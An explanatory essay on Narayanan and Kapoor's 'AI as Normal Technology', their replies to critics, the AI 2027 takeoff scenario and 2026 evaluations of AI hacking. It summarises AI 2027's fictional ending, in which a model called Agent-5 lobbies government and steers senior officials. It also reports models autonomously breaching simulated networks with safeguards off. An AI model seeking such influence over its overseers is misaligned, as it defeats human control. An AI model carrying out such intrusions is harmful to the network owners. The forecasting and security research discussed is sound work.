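# How the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" answered the capability gains of 2025 and 2026

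## What the April 2025 essay claimed

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that artificial intelligence will change the economy and society greatly, but over decades, because people, firms and institutions adopt technology slowly no matter how fast engineers improve it. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the essay in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written a book together, *AI Snake Oil*, and were known for explaining what AI can and cannot do, according to Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025).

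Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean "minor". They mean that AI will take effect through the same social processes as earlier general-purpose technologies (those with uses across most of the economy), and that nobody should think of it as a separate species that determines its own future. They use the phrase to describe today's AI as a tool under human control, to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and to prescribe that people treat it as a tool and keep control of it. In their view, keeping control takes neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. On policy, they favour resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over limits on who may build powerful models.

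*AI as Normal Technology* argues against the view that AI will become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the concept incoherent as usually defined, because they count whatever people can do with their tools, including AI, as human ability. A reader can reject that argument and still accept the essay's economic ones. In a follow-up five months later, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) granted that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so someone can coherently accept one set without the other.

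### Four stages between a model and the economy

The prediction rests on a causal chain, which the authors adapted from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new technologies and practices spread. It needs some vocabulary:

- *Methods* are new AI techniques and models, with the capabilities they bring. The essay's other word for this stage is invention.
- *Applications* are products built on those models that people and firms can use. The essay also calls this innovation.
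- *Adoption* is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology.
- *Diffusion* is the social process by which adoption spreads and deepens.
- *Adaptation* is the reorganisation of work, firms, laws and norms around a technology.

*Deployment*, another term that is important in the later debate, means making a capability available to users. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the guide insists that this does not yet show how many of them use it, for how long, or for what.

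Narayanan gave an example and a separate measure for each stage in a talk at a World Bank conference, with slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The table combines these with the main "speed limits" from the essay and the talk. A speed limit is anything that holds a stage back no matter how good the models are.

| Stage | Example | Speed limits | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Herding around popular ideas; hardware and cost | Benchmarks |
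| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability; knowledge that nobody wrote down | Uplift studies |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning curves; safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisational change; laws and norms | Economic indicators |

The number of machine learning papers has been doubling in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the central ideas behind AI methods change nearly that fast. AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. The essay cites Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more.

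"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a capability-reliability gap separates models from useful products. This gap is the difference between what a system can do on a good attempt and what it does dependably. For example, an agent that usually books the right flight works well in a demonstration but is too unreliable for a good travel service. Developers also need knowledge that organisations hold but have never written down. They have to acquire it sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, while privacy concerns and regulation restrict how much data anyone will share. The essay recommends measuring progress through uplift studies, which test how much better professionals do when they use a finished product in realistic conditions. According to the essay, such studies had generally found modest gains, with AI helping workers more than replacing them, though it names copywriters and translators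 as exceptions.

Early adoption runs at the speed at which people change their habits and learn where a tool fails. Surveys can track it, provided they ask about intensity of use, the share of working time that involves AI, as well as how many people have tried it. (The essay's example is a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.)

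Adaptation is the slowest and least predictable stage. The authors wrote in their guide that user behaviour changes steadily, whereas institutions may not reform and coordination problems may not get solved. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. One would expect AI to show up in economic indicators such as productivity only at this stage.

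The stages also feed back into one another. Developers improve an application by watching people use it, so slow adoption delays improvements to the product as well as the product's effects.

### Electrification

The essay's main historical precedent is the arrival of electric power in American factories. Devine (1983) reconstructed this history in *From Shafts to Wires*. The machine that produced the productivity gains was available about four decades before they appeared.

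In a factory of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system ran all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole plant.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. Factory owners then replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the old shafts for 1,200 looms. This arrangement kept the friction losses, and all the shafting still had to turn to run even a few machines. For plants that used a lot of power, steam often remained cheaper. In 1900, electric motors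 supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to Tim Harford in the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

Factories next adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for one cluster of machines. They then moved to "unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine, and the gains finally appeared. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list the consequences. Without overhead shafts, a building no longer needed heavy bracing or several storeys. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and did not double back. One department could change its layout without stopping the others. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity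 in manufacturing (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it) grew by more than 5% a year, after some thirty years at less than 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that factories benefited from the technology when owners redesigned the layout, hiring, training and organisation of work around it. That is fair, but David and Wright reject a purely technological account of the surge, and some of the other causes they give have little to do with how slowly organisations change. The real price of power from regional utilities fell sharply only after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use less labour. Before the 1920s, scrapping a steam-driven plant that still worked was often unprofitable. So part of the forty-year delay came from waiting until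 electricity was cheap and old buildings were worth replacing.

An office can start using a chatbot without waiting for either of those. The authors accept a version of this point in the guide, where they write that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and has probably made diffusion "slightly faster". We can't tell from a single historical case whether "slightly" is the right word. The economic historian Paul David, whose earlier work on the dynamo the essay cites, made the more general claim in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Writing with computers in mind, he argued that a general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind, which typically take decades to put in place.

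### Where safety sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. In earlier work with colleagues, they had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression on a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because the behaviour of more complex models is harder to predict outside tests and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution.

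Their cautionary example is a tool from the medical-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own testing. University of Michigan researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of those (67%), according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). One cause was that the data were circular. A member of the research team explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so it had partly learned to detect cases that a clinician had already noticed.

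The case is strong evidence about testing but rather awkward evidence that safety slows adoption. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, describe the original tool as a penalised logistic regression, which is much closer to the simple statistics the essay finds in high-stakes settings than to the complex models it blames for the failure. Hundreds of US hospitals had also installed the tool despite its flaws, when by the essay's argument, caution should have stopped it from spreading in such a setting.

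Later events support the essay's argument better. Epic released a revised model in 2022, and Wong and colleagues found that it outperformed the original at all four health systems they studied. It still raises many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flags have sepsis. Three years after the revised model's release, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

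Self-driving cars are the clearer example. Developers improve the system, which lets it drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving it again. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, completed a similar loop in hours. The cars took more than two decades because developers could not responsibly scale up each round as freely as games of chess. *AI as Normal Technology* adds that haste hurt companies in the market. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit, while Waymo, known for conservative deployment, took the lead. In September 2026 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That is slow, though it is still unclear how quickly the remaining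 cities will follow now that the product works.

### The ladder of generality, and why benchmarks mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor use what they call the ladder of generality to answer a possible objection, that these examples all involve narrow systems and a sufficiently general AI would not need a separate product for each task. Each rung is an advance in computing that reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a machine to do something new. Machine learning, for instance, replaced hand-written rules with training examples. The top rung might seem to be artificial general intelligence, a system that does everything without further programming.

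They agree that the effort has collapsed in some fields. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app. But they see no such trend for consequential tasks that nobody can simulate well and where errors are expensive. Nor, they argue, does a more general model remove the rest of the work in a product. The algorithms that choose posts on social media have become steadily more general, and the systems around them still take something like a million lines of code. (This last example is more fragile than the one about cars. A model good enough to write the million lines would weaken it.)

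The same distinction between methods and applications explains the authors' distrust of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. The authors think this reveals very little about whether it can practise law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are very good at, while lawyers spend their days on other work. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

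People who infer economic impact from benchmark scores are likely to overestimate it, because the tasks that benchmarks can measure tend to matter less. A benchmark needs answers that a computer can mark. Sorting legal requests by area of law has such answers, but drafting a filing doesn't, because competent lawyers disagree about strategy, and automating drafting would change the profession most. This argument is a good reason to doubt that a high score means a large economic impact. It is a weaker reason to dismiss rising scores, because a model that improves on benchmarks may also be improving at the unmeasured work, and only studies of real use could show how much.

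### What they forecast, exactly

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that transformative economic and social effects will unfold over decades, at different speeds in different sectors. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, which fits their view that forecasts of AI risk have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to rest on. They did make a few narrower predictions meant to show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Still, the median is hard to test without a spread around it, because half of the possible outcomes are faster and the essay doesn't indicate how much faster they might be.

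They also reject the idea that AI will automate a large part of the economy at a single moment. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move on to work that machines don't yet do, so the list of "economically valuable tasks" changes. In the world they describe, a growing share of human work consists of specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. They don't claim that progress stops there, and say they don't know what comes after.

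"AI as Normal Technology" states that its case for slow impact is "applicable even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. It allows that using AI to improve AI might bring unbounded speedups in methods, but calls a gradual increase in automated research more likely. It made this argument in April 2025, before most of the advances that critics later cited against it.

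The forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" withstands faster technical progress only to the extent that the speed limits lie outside the technology. Laws, licensing boards and a firm's chain of command do not change because a model gets better, but unreliability and the labour of building applications depend partly on the model. If better methods reduce both, faster progress in the laboratory does shorten the path to economic effects, and only the limits on adoption and adaptation still support the forecast.

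*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents surpass humans at virtually every task within about two years, appeared two weeks before the essay, and readers soon compared the two. Rapid advances followed in reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and in coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor responded with further work, including a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser on agent reliability and a June 2026 essay on coding agents.

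## The authors' defence: why better models do not count against slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their fullest answer to the argument from rapid progress in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They reduced their thesis to a single paragraph, which amounts to roughly this argument:

1. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
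2. A long causal chain, running through the four stages from methods to adaptation, separates a gain in capability from a change in society.
3. Many of the limits along that chain lie outside the AI system, for example in regulation, liability, habits and the structure of organisations.
4. Improving an AI system does not remove limits that lie outside it.

Therefore, faster progress in capabilities does not by itself produce fast economic and social change.

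The first two premises are fairly safe. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 can accept both and still think that the chain is short. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which supports the conclusion only if the slowest limits lie outside the system. The third premise, as given here, places only "many" limits there.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that a change takes two years of model development, three of building products, five of learning to use them and fifteen of reorganising firms and laws, or 25 years in all. If models improved instantly, the total would fall to 23 years. If better models also made product-building instant, it would fall to 20. "Decades" stops being the right word only if AI shortens the fifteen years of reorganisation, or if that stage was never going to take fifteen years. (Real stages overlap, so a simple sum is crude.)

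Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think that the slow-changing limits lie outside AI itself. AI is entering a world already full of technology and regulation. Earlier software took many of the available productivity gains, so the part of a workflow that AI speeds up is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The bottleneck is often a rule or other constraint that a better model doesn't remove. They add that in law and science, competition can cancel out the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft twice as many motions, for instance, there is no reason to expect the case to end sooner.

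The third premise is also partly a recommendation, since they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be)" external. A requirement that a doctor approve each prescription holds AI back only as long as legislators keep it. The argument accounts well for the possibility that AI will break through such barriers, but much less well for the possibility that people will remove them because the models have become good.

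The guide also cites a 2021 forecast from the other camp, "What 2026 looks like" by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they think its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. This is decent evidence that nobody can predict social effects from the growth in capabilities, but it doesn't show that the effects will be slow. Some of the surprises that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, such as AI companions and the delusions called "AI psychosis", spread within a few years of the first popular chatbots, and no institution had to reorganise first.

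### Why GPT-5 should have changed nobody's mind

Many people were disappointed when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They told readers that anyone GPT-5 had nudged towards their view might not quite understand it, because their forecast of slow change does not require capabilities to "hit a wall". A disappointing model is therefore no reason to adopt their view, and they wrote that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of it.

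They read GPT-5 as a sign that AI companies were turning from models to products. They thought its most useful feature for ordinary users was a switcher that automatically chose between a quick answer and a reasoning model, because very few people had been selecting the reasoning models themselves. They also pointed to the engineers whom OpenAI sends to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. A company that expected superintelligence to remove all obstacles would have less reason to do this work.

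The rule about evidence follows from the premises. If slow change never depended on weak models, then a model's strength is not direct evidence for or against it. The rule also stops the authors from counting a bad model release in their favour.

The defence is too broad as stated, and other parts of the guide show why. Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would report when agents had crossed the capability thresholds needed for transformative effects in a given field. Crossing a threshold would not guarantee such effects, but they accept that it would test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. In a footnote, they allow that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces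 more capable successors.

So some breakthroughs do matter. A more careful version of the rule would be that a gain in capability is not evidence against slow change, but makes a test of slow change possible. Once a system can do a job dependably and cheaply, firms either reorganise around it quickly or they don't, and what they do is evidence. Before that point, slow adoption tells us little, because unreliable technology would explain it just as well. (Whether the authors have said clearly enough what result would count against them is a separate dispute.)

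### An "almost tautological" thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor think many readers look for a bolder claim in their essay than it contains. The core of the thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society, and anyone who shares that account already accepts the thesis, whatever specific effects they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor believe most people share it without ever having spelled it out, which is why they say the thesis seems "almost tautological" to many readers. They aren't dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones and calling AI normal, so they chose the title "AI as normal technology" rather than "AI as *a* normal technology".

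They bother to state it because people who expect superintelligence reject it. Each side can find its own worldview obvious even though the two contradict each other.

The thesis that a long causal chain lies between capability and impact is easy to defend because it is nearly a tautology, but it doesn't specify how many years the chain takes. Someone could accept every link, expect the whole chain to take six years, and still subscribe to the thesis by the authors' definition while rejecting their forecast of decades. The forecast needs a further premise about how long the stages take, which has to come from history and from data on adoption.

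The guide also warns against seeking a middle position between its view and that of *AI 2027*, as many commentators have done by treating the two as ends of a spectrum. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that each is a coherent worldview with its own account of cause and effect, so a mixture risks being an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". A worldview, as they describe it, includes a vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence and forecasting tools, which all reinforce one another. When the *AI 2027* authors ask what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. They decline to give them a scenario for 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios only make sense inside the other worldview. They also chose not to give a point-by-point answer to a long critique by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, because they thought he had mistaken what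 the disagreement was about.

This is also why they expect to be wrong "wholesale" if they are wrong at all. Their economic expectations all depend on the assumption that even a very capable AI could not get past the limits outside it. If it could, adoption, reorganisation and the labour market would all move faster than they predict.

That seems right about one kind of mixture. Someone who believes that an AI will outperform every human organisation at everything, and also that ordinary office politics will delay it for thirty years, needs to explain how both can be true. It is less convincing about a mixture by sector. The outside limits could be weak in software and strong in medicine, so that the economy changes quickly in some places and slowly in others. That view is coherent. The authors themselves expect different speeds in different sectors, and they could still be wrong about a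 third of the economy.

### Derek Thompson and the problem of misuse

The authors had already said that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap. In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic argument but not the safety one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) called the original essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had read about AI. He thought it fitted the economic evidence: average growth in GDP, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even for radiologists, whose jobs had recently looked vulnerable. He then asked what would follow if the essay was wrong, and set out the case for self-improving AI.

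Kapoor and Narayanan answered two weeks later in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson found AI "abnormal" because its risks emerge without warning, even to the developers, and he thought this justified extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. They disagreed about the regulation, but acknowledged a limit to their own argument, which is that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption.

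Criminal use is a large exception, because the premises that make the economic forecast plausible are mostly false for criminals. Slow diffusion protects society from AI's disruptive effects only where those effects need many people and institutions to act. A criminal with a capable model does not need a procurement department, a retraining programme or a regulator's approval. Reliability probably matters less as well, since an attacker who fails nine times may still profit from the tenth attempt.

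For misuse, then, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a different argument with two parts. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. The other is resilience. They prefer it to "extraordinary" intervention, which they define by three features:

- It is precautionary, restricting activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet demonstrated.
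- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through emergency declarations or executive orders.

An intervention can have any number of these, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

The authors oppose nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, mainly because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls were enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent. Its core techniques are well known, and the authors estimate that widely available models are only a few months behind the best ones. To maintain that gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run), then perhaps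 paid access to capable models, and would end up deciding what research people may publish. Even then, one breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the restrictions ineffective.

They also cite the American government's attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s. Officials imposed export controls, proposed back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The case is a good example of regulators failing to foresee the benefits their restrictions could block. It is a weaker guide to AI, because encryption is mainly a defensive tool and the dispute with Thompson is about tools that can attack.

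Their positive example, computer security, is better. When internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing patches. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. They became core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing than attackers do.

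In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a time the balance was "completely upset", when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that AI might upset it again. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended, and say they don't expect a smooth transition by default. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They also concede that governments have done little. A president can restrict a company alone, but resilience requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of other organisations to act together, which the US federal government isn't known for.

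Narayanan and Kapoor's own framework raises a deeper difficulty, because resilience also has to diffuse through institutions. A hospital that wants AI to check its network must buy a product, train its staff, satisfy its lawyers and replace old equipment, and every speed limit in the original essay applies. An attacker skips most of these steps. If institutions are as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that is a reason to worry less about jobs but more about the security of hospitals.

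The difficulty is smaller for biological weapons than for computer attacks, which have fewer physical steps to guard. As they point out, a biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have practical know-how that is hard to learn from a text. Governments can act on those steps now, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products more carefully, and these measures help whether or not AI is involved.

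### What the hacking results add

Researchers have since learned much about the offensive side of the balance. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, which is turning a known flaw into a working attack.

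The evidence about *finding* flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. People may simply have been searching much harder, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

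Six months later the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, reported a further jump. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in. The designers had given this network stronger security and had not planted any route in. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

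The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, as Thesis9 noted, a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. With most of the defence missing, the test can't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. But it does weaken the comparison with older flaw-finding programs, which search code for weaknesses and leave a person to decide what to do with the results. GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an entire intrusion, so the way the world absorbed the older tools is not much of a guide to how it will absorb this one.

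Events outside the laboratory are more favourable to the authors, at least up to the autumn. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is consistent with defenders getting to the flaws first, but also with attackers running a few months behind. Organisations such as schools may also not have installed the patches.

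The same article was about a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep pace. Chismon, whose job is to improve defences, was describing a difficulty close to the one above. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) went further, warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, blaming years of "tech on the cheap", and calling for urgent investment in resilience.

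So British officials recommend the same remedy as Kapoor and Narayanan, but are considerably more alarmed about the time available. The two views are more compatible than they might seem. Restricting access for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can help a lot if defenders use those months, and the reply to Thompson allows for this. But in 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan generally advised that people could worry less about the speed of capability development, because they could concentrate on deployment. For hacking, that speed matters a great deal because it determines how long defenders have.

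### "The missing quadrant"

In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) placed the lab on a chart with two axes: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects.

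People who take only the power seriously expect superintelligence to eliminate the bottlenecks. The authors put many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who agree about the power but want to slow it down. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues count resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a harm of that attitude. STABL takes both the power and the bottlenecks seriously. Using two axes instead of one also answers the people who kept looking for a middle ground, since a position can be far along both.

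Kapoor and colleagues leave their central economic claim unchanged. They hold that human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will determine how fast society transforms, and they link to the April 2025 essay for this.

Kapoor and colleagues also propose a programme for changing the limits. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials take years however quickly AI discovers drugs, so superintelligence would not rapidly cure nearly all diseases, as some people predict. But they complain that the conversation usually stops there. They want to ask whether trials could be faster, what stands in the way of testing drugs by computer simulation, and how regulators might work differently. This makes the forecast of slow change less fixed than it sounded in 2025. If STABL succeeds, some of the limits that the forecast depends on will weaken, and AI will change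 medicine sooner.

The essay makes several concessions, mostly of emphasis. None of its four opening theses contains the word "normal". In them, the authors call AI transformative and the present a "turbulent period", and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, which suggests they are not very comfortable about misuse. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that keeping AI under control without alignment (giving it goals that match human intentions) did not seem particularly hard. The 2026 essay lists alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. That essay also has a third author, so some changes of wording may not mean that Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds.

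Narayanan and Kapoor's position has shifted most clearly on self-improvement. In September 2025 they said that their argument held even if AI began to improve its own capabilities, and put their doubts in a footnote. In a keynote the following July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. He gave recursive self-improvement as the example, though he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This defence is narrower than the 2025 one, because it allows that self-improvement could make the framework wrong. By November, measuring progress towards self-improvement was the first item on STABL's research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that self-improvement is close, because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to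 check and on open-ended ones.

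## The case that capability will overtake slow adoption

The people who disagree most with Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will soon be able to improve itself, and most of their beliefs about the pace of change depend on that. *AI 2027*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI could overtake humans at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean.

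Kokotajlo and his co-authors reached that date without assuming that people adopt technology quickly. In their scenario, the first AI agents struggle to find many users in 2025, and in late 2026 the US Department of Defense is still integrating AI slowly because of its bureaucracy and procurement rules. They accept a good deal of this friction but claim that it will stop mattering.

### How the scenario works

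The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research.

1. Coding agents help human researchers. By early 2026, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI, so a week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half.
2. AI takes over the coding. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a "superhuman coder", which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed.
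3. AI takes over the research. By September 2027, the newest model is better than any human at AI research, including the choice of which experiments to run, and the human staff can barely follow.
4. The AI researchers design their own successors, which reach superintelligence in December 2027.

All that programming in March 2027 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would without AI, because researchers still need computing power for experiments and have to wait for them to run. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) similarly estimated that coding would become roughly 100 times faster and research as a whole about five times faster. So the AI Futures Project does allow for bottlenecks inside the laboratory.

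For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without extra computing power or help from AI. They then estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Human-only research needed to reach the next milestone (median and 80% interval) | Speed of research relative to humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
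| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | | 2,000 times |

Nineteen years of human research takes about nine months at 25 times the human rate, and less than one month at 250 times. Without the speed-ups, the medians add up to well over a century, so the fast forecast depends almost entirely on the speed-ups in the last column. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they relied heavily on intuitive judgement because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate from. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

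In the AI 2027 scenario, one place where slow adoption stops mattering is inside OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer that uses its own model for research. Because OpenBrain needs no outside buyer, licence or retrained workforce to do this, the slow stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads hardly apply.

The other is in the outside world, after AI has become superintelligent. In the darker ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a model called Agent-5 lobbies the government and advises most senior officials. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where officials waive red tape and AI directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Even then, the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines faster than ever before but at an "excruciatingly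 slow" speed.

Slow adoption is a weak objection to the part of AI 2027 set inside the laboratory. Someone who doubts that part has to argue that AI research itself will hit obstacles. The part about the outside world depends on many more events. Governments choose to lift regulations, partly because they fear each other's weapons and partly because officials trust the AI's advice. AI 2027 compares this with the Second World War, when countries turned car factories into aircraft factories. That is a fair precedent for institutions moving fast, but those governments were already fighting a war that their voters knew about.

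### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They declined to respond point by point but answered parts of it in their guide that September.

Alexander argued that "AI as Normal Technology" had measured the speed of adoption so far by studying the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital that buys a tool for predicting sepsis needs meetings, a contract and training sessions, but a doctor who wants ChatGPT to check a treatment plan just types it in. Alexander, himself a doctor, wrote that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly. AI is general enough, and enough like a human assistant, that individuals can fit it into their work without waiting for their institutions.

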